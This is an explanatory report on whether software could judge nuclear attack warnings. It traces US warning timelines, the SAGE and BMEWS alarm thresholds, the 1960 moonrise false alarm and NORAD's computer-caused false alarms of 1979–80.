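# Could Software Judge Whether a Nuclear Attack Warning Is Real? Rules, False Alarms and Human Assessment

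## How missile attack warnings are produced and judged

An early-warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect missile launches and report a possible attack. These systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov dismissed a satellite warning partly because it showed so few missiles. He later said that people who start a war "don't start it with only five missiles." Could a program dismiss a warning for the same reason?

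Sankaran (2019), in *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, proposed an algorithm that would set out the evidence that an alert is false when everyone in the chain of command fears that it is real. Whether such an algorithm could work depends on what data it would have and how many minutes would remain. Following a single warning from the launch to the national leader makes both clearer.

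### One warning, minute by minute

A satellite usually supplies the first evidence. Its infrared sensor detects the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and the system compares that signature with those of missiles that satellites have observed before. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, explains that this comparison produces mistakes because other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground give similar infrared readings. It adds that engineers cannot simply make the sensor less sensitive, because it would then miss real missiles.

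*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) is one expert's unofficial reconstruction of what happens in the United States after Russia launches a land-based missile with a flight time of about half an hour. The right-hand column below subtracts Blair's times from minute 27, when he expects the first warheads to explode.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
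| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the exhaust | 26 |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | 23 |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and connect advisers | 18–23 |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the President on the threat and the response options | 17–18 |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; computers update the predicted targets | 12–17 |
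| 10–17 | The President deliberates | 10–17 |
| 17–20 | The President gives an order; the Pentagon's war room checks his identity and transmits it | 7–10 |
| 20–27 | Crews authenticate the order and fire land-based missiles | 0–7 |

The warning teams in the second row work at Strategic Command and at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of air and missile attack on North America. They have about three minutes, and only satellite data, to produce the report that determines whether the President hears about the warning. Radar data arrives only after he has heard his options. A program to help the teams judge a warning would therefore have to work either very early, with satellite data alone, or somewhat later, with both satellite and radar data, when the President is already on the call.

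Estimates differ on how much of that time the President would have. Blair's timetable leaves him about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts who estimate that he would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, gives "at best 2-3 minutes" for weighing the options. The figures probably differ partly because they cover different steps.

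A missile from a submarine near the coast can land before this timetable is complete. Sankaran gives flight times of eight to 35 minutes. If the flight takes eight minutes, satellite detection at minute one leaves seven minutes, and a confidence report at minute four leaves four. The briefing that Blair places at minutes nine and ten would begin after the missile had landed. The American system saves some time by shortening the route for some data, but very little remains. In 1980, as Hart and Goldwater described it, the satellites and the coastal Pave Paws radars, which watch for submarine launches, sent their data directly to all four major command posts at once, while the other sensors reported to NORAD first. The National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, recounts in *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) how a White House military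 aide received a false report of a submarine launch off Oregon in October 1979 and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

### The three conferences

Officers assess sensor data in a series of telephone conferences before a warning reaches the President. In 1980, duty officers at the command posts first held a Missile Display Conference to look at the data together, which ended when the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat. If he saw a possible threat, a Threat Assessment Conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could order first steps to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference added the President and all other senior personnel.

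Hart and Goldwater counted these meetings over the eighteen months to June 1980. Officers held 3,703 routine Missile Display Conferences, which dealt with harmless detections and sensor changes, and another 147 to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. They also held four Threat Assessment Conferences, one of them over a real Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles, but had never held a Missile Attack Conference.

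However, a White House notification table from February 1977, published by the National Security Archive, directs that a Threat Assessment Conference move immediately to a Missile Attack Conference if NORAD's assessment is medium or high. This step therefore depended largely on one command's graded judgement. The conference names have since changed. According to Hayes (2026), *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, a 2011 Strategic Command instruction refers to National Event and National Threat conferences.

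### Why the judgement cannot wait

The timetable is tight because the war plans include launch on warning, the option of firing missiles after a warning of attack but before the attacking warheads explode. The alternative is to absorb the attack and retaliate only after verifying that it took place. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) attributes the appeal of launch on warning to the growing accuracy of missiles, which put even hardened silos and command centres at risk. If the defender fires in time, the incoming warheads hit empty silos. Submarines at sea do not face this danger, so the main reason to launch quickly is the vulnerability of the silos and of the people and equipment that transmit the orders.

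In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command, which then ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, favoured "fire on warning" as the answer to submarine strikes on the missile silos (National Security Archive, 2019). Launch on warning and a variant, launch under attack, entered American war plans in the Carter and Reagan years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls the present American policy launch under attack, and describes it as an option to fire land-based missiles after Russia has launched and before the Russian missiles destroy their targets. That policy meets the definition of launch on warning given above.

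Writers have not used the terms "launch under attack" and "launch on warning" consistently, which affects how their conclusions should be read. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, treated the two as separate policies and found accidental war "not very probable" under launch under attack and significantly more likely under launch on warning. Other writers of the period used the terms interchangeably.

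How much harm a mistaken dismissal does depends on the country's plan for responding. A country that plans to absorb the attack first has room to doubt a warning, because explosions on its territory will soon settle the question. Under launch on warning, the same doubt may lead to the loss of its land-based missiles. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts outside the US government question launch on warning because the time pressure could itself start a war by accident. The Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, warns that leaders who wait might still have to respond quickly after the first strikes. It considers an attack aimed at the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time.

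### Two kinds of sensor

Since a false warning could set all this in motion, the American system relies on agreement between two sensors that work on different physical principles, which officials call "dual phenomenology". A satellite detects the heat of a burning motor, while a radar tracks a solid object in flight. Solar glare can mislead an infrared sensor, and an old rocket body in a decaying orbit can mislead a radar, but Borning thought the chance of simultaneous false alerts very small under normal circumstances.

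The argument holds only as far as the two reports are independent. A common-cause error is a single fault that produces errors in several supposedly independent checks at once. For instance, if satellite and radar data pass through the same computer, a failure there can corrupt both.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), by a serving Air Force officer, stated that no significant action follows until a second source verifies the satellite sighting, except where there is "early, substantial single-source evidence". The article did not define "substantial", but the number of missiles is an obvious candidate. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) notes that the US warning satellites of the 1970s could help distinguish tests from a real attack by the number of launches and their trajectories. So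 counting missiles was part of American attack assessment well before Petrov's night on duty. Petrov, however, used a low count to override a system that reported high certainty.

### The sensor networks in 2026

The United States still combines satellites with ground radars. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed lists two generations of infrared satellites, and radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, North Dakota, Greenland and Britain. Hayes acknowledges that newer orders may have replaced it but considers the main design unchanged. In 2025 the US Space Force announced that it had accepted a new mobile ground system meant to keep satellite warning working under attack. The workload has grown greatly. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on a quiet shift at the Colorado base that runs the satellites, compared with hundreds in a day during recent wars. A useful count of launches must therefore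 now be limited to missiles heading for the country in question. Hayes also doubts that a system built around ballistic missiles can give early warning of cruise missiles and drones.

The information on Russia is older. In *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher who served in the Soviet Air Force, described a network that had decayed badly and was recovering. At the end of 2014, Russia had three Soviet-era warning satellites. According to the newspaper *Kommersant*, one had malfunctioned and the other two provided coverage for only a few hours a day. For most of the day, then, no satellite report could have confirmed or contradicted a radar warning. By 2019, Russia had modern Voronezh radars on its own territory and was rebuilding its satellite layer. Ryabikhin wrote that only Russia and the United States had full-scale systems and that the other nuclear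 states, including China, were still developing theirs. China has had seven years to build since then, so his remark may not describe its network in 2026.

### What a program might be asked to do

Software could do three quite different jobs in all this, and arguments about "AI in nuclear command" often run them together.

One task in judging a warning is to classify a single detected object, which computers have done for decades. Dickson reported in *Atop the world, a continuous eye on missiles ‘launched in anger’*, for *Stars and Stripes*, that the Thule radar in Greenland is sensitive enough to detect a flock of geese. Algorithms use an object's size and speed to classify it as threatening or not, and the radar computes where it came from and where it will land. The crew then passes the track to the command centre, where, in the words of the squadron's operations officer, "people will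 determine if we're under attack."

Attack assessment is the judgement of whether a reported attack is real, how large it is and what it is aimed at. Because it concerns the event as a whole, even a perfect classifier of single objects would not settle it. Four correctly identified missiles may be part of a training exercise. Petrov did this job, and this report asks whether software could do it.

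Hart and Goldwater recommended that the United States keep responsibility for assessing an attack separate from responsibility for responding to it, arguing that both tasks would arise in a moment of extreme tension and require different considerations. Practice seems to have moved away from this separation. Blair noted that Strategic Command, whose head briefs the President on nuclear options, had over time become more central to assessing the attack as well.

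Russia has automated the assessment of warnings more than the United States has. According to Ryabikhin, each Russian warning carries a threat level, which the system changes automatically. An operator can report through a separate channel that the warning should go no further. The designers first planned a visual channel for operators to evaluate the satellite picture, but later removed it. They argued that highly qualified specialists write and test the algorithm in advance, whereas operators have less training and are subject to emotion. Ryabikhin counters that the algorithms rest on models of what an enemy might do, and that no one can foresee every natural event, emergency or provocation and write it into them.

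### Two errors and a rule

A warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a warning of attack when no attack is under way. A missed attack is a real attack that people or machines dismiss as a false alarm or do not report. Moving the threshold at which a given sensor reports a threat makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Marsh held that this trade-off is unavoidable, but a better sensor, or a second independent one, can reduce both errors. The United States sets the threshold differently for different purposes. Hayes explains that commanders accept more false reports in exchange for faster warning of short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, while strategic warning to the President is supposed to be "unambiguous".

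Where to set the threshold depends partly on the base rate, meaning how often real attacks occur compared with false alarms. The conference counts give a rough idea of this rate, with 147 possibly threatening detections in eighteen months and no attack. An officer who knew only this would be strongly inclined to doubt that the next detection was an attack. But the figures come from peacetime, and an officer in a grave crisis could not rely on them as much.

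A missile-count rule compares the number of missiles reported with the number that doctrine predicts. If doctrine predicts hundreds and the screen shows five, the rule indicates that a false alarm is more likely. The comparison is trivial to code, but the expected number is a problem because it comes from a belief about how the enemy would begin a war, not from a sensor. If an enemy chose to begin with five missiles, the rule would class a real attack as a probable false alarm.

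## Computed alarm levels in SAGE and BMEWS, and the moonrise of October 1960

Around 1960, American warning computers began to compare the activity their radars picked up with the amount on an ordinary day, and to raise an alarm if it was far higher. Engineers could measure that ordinary level, unlike the expected number in a missile-count rule.

In July 1963 a US Air Force report by Vaughan and Virnelson described two methods of this kind, one for aircraft and one for missiles. Both were forms of raid recognition, then the term for estimating whether all current air or missile activity together amounts to an attack. Computers were already making such estimates in October 1960, when one raised its highest alarm level because the moon had risen.

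### Counting unidentified aircraft

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the computer network that directed North America's defence against bombers. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Air Defense*, radar stations across northern Canada and Alaska would have detected intruding bombers early, and radars throughout Canada and the United States would then have tracked them. Those radars sent their data to SAGE centres, which sent orders to squadrons of interceptor aircraft.

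On any given day some aircraft over North America were unidentified, often for routine reasons such as a pilot straying from his flight plan. One unidentified aircraft was therefore weak evidence of an attack, but thirty at once might be strong evidence. The "critical number" method counted the unidentified aircraft and compared the count with a threshold. Analysts set the threshold from normal peacetime traffic, so they did not have to predict how the Soviet Union would begin a war.

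An example with invented numbers shows how such a threshold behaves. Suppose a region has an average of four unidentified aircraft at any moment, which appear independently of one another. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent events, then gives the chance that normal traffic alone will reach a given threshold. The last two columns assume that the radars see every raiding bomber, that nobody identifies any of them, and that normal traffic continues.

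| Count that raises the alarm | Chance that normal traffic reaches it | Chance of detecting a raid of 5 | Chance of detecting a raid of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.1% | 76% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 37% | 100% |
| 12 | 0.09% | 11% | 91% |

In the example, raising the threshold from 8 to 12 makes false alarms more than fifty times rarer and hardly affects the detection of ten bombers. But the program then misses a raid of five about eight times out of nine, because five bombers raise the alarm only if at least seven ordinary aircraft happen to be unidentified at the same moment. Vaughan and Virnelson stated this trade-off between detecting small raids and avoiding false alarms.

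The threshold also depends on an accurate estimate of normal traffic. If the average in the example rises from four unidentified aircraft to six, perhaps because of a holiday or bad weather, the chance that normal traffic reaches 12 rises from 0.09% to 2%. The program would keep using the old threshold, so false alarms would become about twenty times more frequent even though Soviet activity had not changed.

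### Weighing radar detections

Missiles were a different problem because they did not regularly fly over the North Pole. On an ordinary day, almost everything a missile-warning radar reported would be an error of some kind.

The US Air Force issued its requirement for the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, or BMEWS, on 7 November 1957, about five weeks after the Soviet Union launched its first satellite. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified history from the US Air Defense Command, the network was to aspire to complete reliability, work in all weathers, and give at least 15 minutes' warning, enough for interceptors and bombers to take off. The planners also wanted it to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but they did not mention the moon.

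The system's main search radar had a reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. It sent out two flat fans of radio energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and its beams swept from side to side every few seconds. A missile on its way to North America would climb through the lower fan and then the upper one. From the missile's position, course and speed, a computer could estimate its path and predict where it would land to within about 300 miles. A second type of radar could lock onto a single object and follow it. Ray writes that this tracking radar reduced false alarms and supplied the data for predicting impact areas. But to save money, the Air Force opened the first site, at Thule in Greenland, with four search radars and no tracker.

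The method that Vaughan and Virnelson described for BMEWS, "critical weight", weighted each detection by its reliability and limited how much weak detections could add to the total. A plain count would have worked badly with these radars because a brief blip in one fan would have counted as much as a clear track through both. The computer compared the weighted total with thresholds for three time spans, three areas and three false-alarm probabilities, which made 27 comparisons if every combination had its own threshold. Using several time spans helps because a short one reveals a large salvo quickly, while a long one can reveal a slower attack that never produces many detections at once.

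In another example, with invented numbers, a missile-like track through both fans scores 10 points. A detection in only one fan scores 1 point, and these detections can add at most 5 points in total. If the points for one area within five minutes reach 6, they raise a low alarm; 12 points raise a middle alarm, and 20 the highest.

| Detections in five minutes | Total without the cap | Total with the cap | Alarm with the cap |
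|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in a single fan | 40 | 5 | None |
| 1 track and 40 in a single fan | 50 | 15 | Middle |
| 2 tracks and 3 in a single fan | 23 | 23 | Highest |
| 5 tracks | 50 | 50 | Highest |

The cap protects against common-cause error. Forty blips from one faulty generator are only one piece of evidence, and the cap prevents them from adding up to an attack even if nobody knows about the fault. It does not protect against a fault that produces convincing tracks.

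The last row matters most for Petrov's kind of reasoning. Under the critical weight method, five good tracks raise the highest alarm because they almost never occur on an ordinary day. A missile-count rule would treat the same five tracks as a probable false alarm because they don't resemble the attack that planners expect. Five missiles can easily be both abnormal and unlike the expected attack, and then somebody has to decide which matters more.

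Vaughan and Virnelson left the severe responses to a commander, and the method gives a strong reason for doing so. An alarm level shows that the radars have picked up more than usual, but it does not identify the cause, which may not be an attack. Officers can telephone the radar site or send crews to their aircraft every time the level rises, because a mistake does little harm and they can reverse it, but they cannot recall a launched missile.

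The same division of work applied at NORAD's combat operations centre in Colorado Springs. According to Ray, the display there showed the estimated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, the condition of the radar sites, signs of jamming, a "five-minute threat summary index" and the alarm levels. NORAD's commander was to act on this information. Strategic Air Command and three offices in the Pentagon received nearly all of it at the same time.

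### The alarm of 5 October 1960

Thule reached initial operating capability on 1 October 1960. Four days later, the rising moon set off NORAD's alarm level five, which Ray describes as the "highest at the time". The system reported that something had penetrated the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, the upper fan. It produced no impact predictions, so NORAD staff treated the report as a false alarm.

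The computer probably confused the moon with missiles because of how a radar measures distance. A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. This one had a range of about 2,500 nautical miles, and an echo from that distance returns in about three hundredths of a second. The moon is nearly a quarter of a million miles away, so its echo takes about 2.6 seconds. If the radar sent pulses about as often as its range allowed, it had sent dozens more before the echo of the first came back from the moon. Equipment that timed this echo from the most recent pulse would have placed the moon within the radar's normal range. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular account, puts the computed distance at 3,500 kilometres, which is consistent with this explanation.

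Radars had only recently become strong enough for the problem to arise. The Pentagon's office for research and engineering wrote in a missile-defence assessment of April 1961 that a radar echo from the moon had been considered remarkable a few years earlier (DDRE, 1961). By then such echoes had become numerous and powerful. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, points out that nobody considered the problem while designing the system, and that it was discovered only once the system was in use.

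The delay between the two fans was itself a sign of error, because a missile would climb from one to the other in a few minutes at most. Ray's figure of 20 minutes is probably too short for the moon, which climbs no more than about 3.4 degrees an hour at Thule's latitude and would need about an hour to rise from 3.5 to 7 degrees. The width of the beams may account for part of the difference. Either delay is too long for a ballistic missile, but the sign came too late to be of much use. BMEWS gave between 15 and 37 minutes' warning, so the first warheads of a real attack might have landed before the moon reached the upper fan.

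It is unclear how the program reached level five. Under a cap like the one Vaughan and Virnelson described, echoes in the lower fan alone should not have raised the alarm level much. Either the 1960 program had no effective cap, or it scored the moon's echoes as reliable detections. Their report came almost three years after the event, and the Air Force may have changed the method in between, perhaps because of alarms like this one.

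### The officers' reasons for doubt

Today I Found Out includes more people in its account. Colonel Robert Gould, the senior officer on duty, could not reach NORAD's commander, who was aboard an aircraft, so he telephoned the deputy commander, Air Marshal Roy Slemon of the Royal Canadian Air Force. Slemon noticed that the computer could not predict an impact point and that the system was reporting far more missiles than the Soviet Union was thought to have. He asked NORAD's chief of intelligence, Brigadier General Harris Hull, where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviet Union would not launch a massive strike on the country its leader was visiting.

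Of these three cues, only the missing impact predictions also appear in Ray's history. This cue is the easiest of the three to program, because the computer already had the information. The system raised the highest alarm but could not work out where any missile would land, and the officers noticed the contradiction. A programmer could have added a rule that marked any high alarm without predicted impact points as doubtful.

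But such a rule would have been less safe than it appears. Thule did not yet have the tracking radar meant to supply data for impact predictions. Workers began building it that month and finished in July 1961. Until then the computer could only estimate paths from the search radars, so it might also have failed to predict where some real missiles would land. NORAD's staff evidently still expected predictions, since they drew a conclusion from their absence. Nobody knows how often the system would have produced them in a real attack, because it had never been tried on one.

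Slemon doubted the warning because it showed too many missiles, the opposite of Petrov's reason. A missile-count rule therefore needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. The upper limit has a firmer basis, because a country can choose to fire fewer missiles than expected but cannot fire more than it has. Setting that limit still requires an estimate of how many it has. Today I Found Out states that American intelligence knew of only four Soviet intercontinental missiles in October 1960. According to Ray, when the Air Force planned BMEWS in 1957, intelligence estimates were that the Soviet Union would be able to launch 100 by 1960. A report of 50 missiles would have been absurd by the first figure but quite possible by the second, so a program still using the 1957 estimate would have let it pass.

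Khrushchev's whereabouts were evidence independent of the radar, because no fault at Thule could have affected them. A massive attack on the United States while he was in New York would have been very strange. A program could have used his location only if somebody had thought beforehand to record it and to write a rule about what it implied. If the story is accurate, Slemon thought of the question during the alarm, without such preparation. Khrushchev's visit to New York is public record, but Ray does not mention the conversation, which is a reason for some caution about how much it contributed to the decision.

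The BMEWS sites at Clear, in Alaska, and Fylingdales, in England, were not yet operating in October 1960, so Today I Found Out cannot be right to list their failure to confirm the contact as a further cue. Ray dates Clear's initial operating capability to September 1961 and Fylingdales's to September 1963. If anyone at NORAD was reassured because these sites reported nothing, he was mistaken, since a site that does not yet work would also report nothing during an attack. Software can make the same error if it stores "no detection" and "no data" in the same way.

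### How many missiles, and how close to a response

Accounts differ widely on the number of missiles. A newspaper report from the early 1960s, *4-Minute Nightmare False Signal Hints Attack, Sends U. S. Bombers to Runways*, mentions a false signal that one missile was on its way. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* gives "dozens", and Today I Found Out gives nearly 1,000. Ray gives no number, and his list of what NORAD's display showed does not include a simple count of missiles, though the list may be incomplete.

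All three figures may describe the same echo. The search radar swept the sky every few seconds and had no tracker to show that successive detections came from one object. A single return every three seconds would produce 400 in 20 minutes, so the same echo could have been reported as one object or as hundreds of returns. This is a guess, and none of the figures deserves much confidence. Slemon's cue about the size of the Soviet arsenal is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on the largest of the three.

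Accounts disagree just as much about how close the alarm came to causing a response. The most frightening version is in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology that quotes a book by Marc Ian Barasch. In this version, aircraft scrambled, crews fuelled missiles and officers had their fingers on buttons for twenty minutes until someone worked out the cause. But it calls the Greenland radar "White Alice", which according to Ray was a communications network in Alaska. The twenty minutes may also be a distorted memory of the interval that Ray reports between the two fans.

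The documents describe a calmer response. Ray writes only that NORAD personnel treated the report as false. The National Security Archive writes that it was "quickly understood to be false", citing *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 history for the Pentagon by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues. Official historians may prefer to portray their own command as calm, and the newspaper report does state that Strategic Air Command "responded quickly" before stopping well short of war. It is therefore plausible that bomber crews took some precautions. The book's account of fuelled missiles and fingers on buttons needs better evidence, since the book gets the radar's name wrong.

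Today I Found Out also claims that level five gave Slemon the authority to order a retaliatory strike. The newspaper report, which was mainly about a later false alarm, contradicts this. It explained that the President would have made the decision, and that leaders would have had at least two hours to check before anyone sent a final "go" signal. They probably had that long because the bombers of the time could take off on a warning and still turn back. So the officers at NORAD in 1960 could doubt a warning with less risk than later crews under launch on warning.

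### Cars and satellites

Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, within a few weeks by Wright's account. Ray calls the fix permanent, but false alarms continued.

The next false reports came from electrical interference at the sites. Investigators traced it to vehicles near the radar reflectors and to signal generators that technicians used while servicing the receivers. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to shielded rooms. These reports involved only one fan, and NORAD's staff did not overreact to them. A cap on weak detections would also have dealt with them.

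Satellites were harder to dismiss because they passed through both fans, as a missile would. By 1961 enough satellites and fragments were in orbit to trigger alarms at both Thule and Clear. The cap in critical weight would not have helped much, because an object that crosses both fans looks like strong evidence, so the system needed a fix specific to satellites. In July 1961 engineers installed a modification that kept satellite data from generating false alarms.

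In less than a year, BMEWS had produced three kinds of false alarm, and engineers had found a lasting remedy for each after it occurred. The 1957 requirement had specified protection against meteors and the atmosphere, the causes that planners could think of in advance. Ryabikhin's objection to the Russian algorithms, that nobody can foresee every natural event and write it into them, applies equally to BMEWS. The remedies did work, though. Written rules are better than memory in one respect, because a program that accounts for the moon will still do so when a new crew comes on duty.

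### What "99.9 percent" probably meant

Several accounts give a probability of attack for the moonrise alarm. Wright reports that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent", and History News Network's *A History of Nuclear False Alarms* describes a 99.9 percent chance that missiles were crossing the Atlantic. If these accounts are correct, the computer gave a near-certain probability of attack when there was none.

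The figure could also mean only that normal activity would stay below the threshold for that alarm 99.9 percent of the time. That is a much weaker claim, because it gives the chance of no alarm when nothing unusual is happening rather than the chance of an attack when the alarm has sounded. In the SAGE example above, normal traffic stays below 12 unidentified aircraft 99.9 percent of the time, but a count of 12 does not necessarily mean a 99.9 percent chance of attack. That chance depends partly on the base rate of real attacks.

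Vaughan and Virnelson's definition of alarm levels supports the weaker meaning, because their levels came from thresholds with preset false-alarm probabilities. If the highest level had a false-alarm probability of 0.1 percent, an officer could accurately have called it the 99.9 percent level, and a journalist could easily have mistaken this for the chance of war. The program also had no obvious way to calculate the chance of war. Engineers could use records of ordinary days to estimate how often normal activity would exceed a threshold, but there were no records of Soviet missile attacks from which to estimate the other probabilities this required.

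This inference has gaps. Ray gives the alarm level but no percentage. The definition dates from 1963, and Ray's phrase "highest at the time" suggests that the scale changed after 1960. An official in 1960 may also have misunderstood the number and told reporters that the system was 99.9 percent certain of an attack.

Suppose the weaker meaning applies and, again with invented numbers, the computer checks one threshold every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If normal activity exceeds the threshold in 0.1 percent of checks, the crew would see a false alarm at this level about every three and a half days. After a month they would know that "99.9 percent" did not mean war. A crew in its first week would not have had that experience, and Thule had been operating for four days.

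Even the weaker statement was wrong on 5 October, because its description of normal activity left out the moon. Even if the calculation was correct for meteors and radio noise, it was useless for any source it did not include. The true chance of a level-five alarm in an ordinary week at Thule was far above 0.1 percent, since a moonrise in view of the radar was enough to cause one.

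## NORAD's false attacks of 1979 and 1980

The false alarms of 9 November 1979 and of 3 and 6 June 1980 came from the computers that processed NORAD's warnings and passed them to the other command posts. The satellites and radars worked normally and detected no attack, whereas in the 1960 false alarm the Thule radar had picked up a real echo. A fault in the computers can put any number of missiles on a screen, including the number that planners expect in an attack.

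### A simulated attack on live screens

In November 1979 NORAD scheduled a test of new warning software at its headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. According to the US Space Force, the test simulated a third world war on an off-line backup system and used hundreds of artificial launch messages. On 9 November test data of this kind entered the live system, which automatically sent a false attack warning to the other command centres. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the leak lasted three minutes.

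Nobody found out exactly how the 1979 false alarm happened, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the "precise mode of failure could not be replicated." Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, and many later accounts repeat this. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls that story a distortion, because the data came from software that was testing NORAD's main warning computers. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but did not get the money.

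The screens showed a full-scale attack, with 1,400 missiles according to the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, the kind of attack that officers had practised answering. Somebody had written the scenario to resemble such an attack, so any rule that accepts a warning because it looks like the expected attack, including a missile-count rule, would have accepted this one.

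Wright adds that the attack appeared at all four main command posts: NORAD, Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate in Maryland. This was a clear case of common-cause error. All four posts were displaying the same messages from the same computer, so their agreement was very little evidence that the attack was real.

Officers cleared the alarm by checking the sensor data, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained in a memorandum to President Carter included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received satellite and radar data directly, and officers there noticed within 60 seconds that the data did not fit a mass attack. NORAD's own staff began to notice inconsistencies after about a minute. The satellites were working but showed no launches, and the radars had detected no submarine missiles,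 although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. According to Wright, the warning centre also communicated with the radar sites, whose radars had detected no attack.

Brown wrote that a Threat Assessment Conference, one level below the conference that includes the President, judged the threat false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation counts eight minutes from when the test data appeared to NORAD's assessment. The two figures may start or stop at different events. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could land in eight minutes.

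NORAD launched ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without him. Accounts disagree about the nuclear forces. Wright writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes, while Gulf News, relaying *The New York Times*, mentions only a "low level alert" at missile bases. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered extra alert measures for any nuclear force. Brown is probably right about the bomber crews because, although he had reason to sound reassuring, a false statement about them would have been easy to expose. Missile crews may have received some notice that he did not count as an alert measure.

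### Test data again, in March 1980

Brown also assured Carter that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March the computer at a Pave Paws radar site not yet in service classified a simulated target as real. On 6 March, during a test of satellite warning, a switch at a ground station in Australia was in the wrong position and the station transmitted test data as real. The test team had notified all participants 72 hours ahead, kept an open telephone line and switched on warning lights at NORAD. Everyone concerned recognised the error at once, and no forces reacted.

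On 6 March, it helped to know that a test was in progress, a fact missing from the warning data. A program could use that fact if someone entered the test schedule. It should not dismiss a warning just because a test is in progress, since a real attack could begin during one, but it could require confirmation from sensors outside the test.

### Zeros that became twos

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending messages over them. Borning explains that these filler messages had the same form as attack messages, with a zero in the field for the number of missiles. A filler message therefore differed from a report of a major attack by a few digits. The system applied none of the standard methods for detecting errors in these messages.

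In the spring of 1980 a chip failed in the small computer that put NORAD's results into message form. Hart and Goldwater report that the computer replaced some of the zeros in the messages with 2s, at random, and sent different errors to different command posts. In the usual binary codes for digits, 0 ends in 0000 and 2 ends in 0010, so a single wrong bit can turn 000 into 002 or 200.

The fault first appeared on 28 May. Brown reported in a memorandum to Carter, the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), that Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, while the alternate command centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

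The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. The table draws on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), which combined Brown's memorandum, Hart and Goldwater's report and the NORAD chronology *3/6 June False Indications* (National Security Archive). Some of the times are approximate.

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200; no other command post shows any |
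| 2 | Strategic Air Command orders bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3–4 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything; the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a Missile Display Conference; shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles appear, all marked as having already landed |
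| 24 | He raises it to a Threat Assessment Conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command begins launching its airborne command post |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports that there is no threat |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, and a minute later Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

On 6 June the fault returned while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. After the first incident, and less than three days before the second, engineers had used fresh data to write software that would recognise a repeat of this one known fault. Brown told Carter that the software failed to identify the fault when it recurred.

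Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces notes that the numbers 6 and 9,000 do not fit the official explanation. A 6 (0110 in binary) and a 9 (1001) each need two wrong bits, and neither of the bits in the 9 is the one that produces a 2. The chip may have corrupted messages in more ways than the reports describe, and a filter that looked only for stray 2s would have missed some of the errors.

### Three minutes or thirty-two

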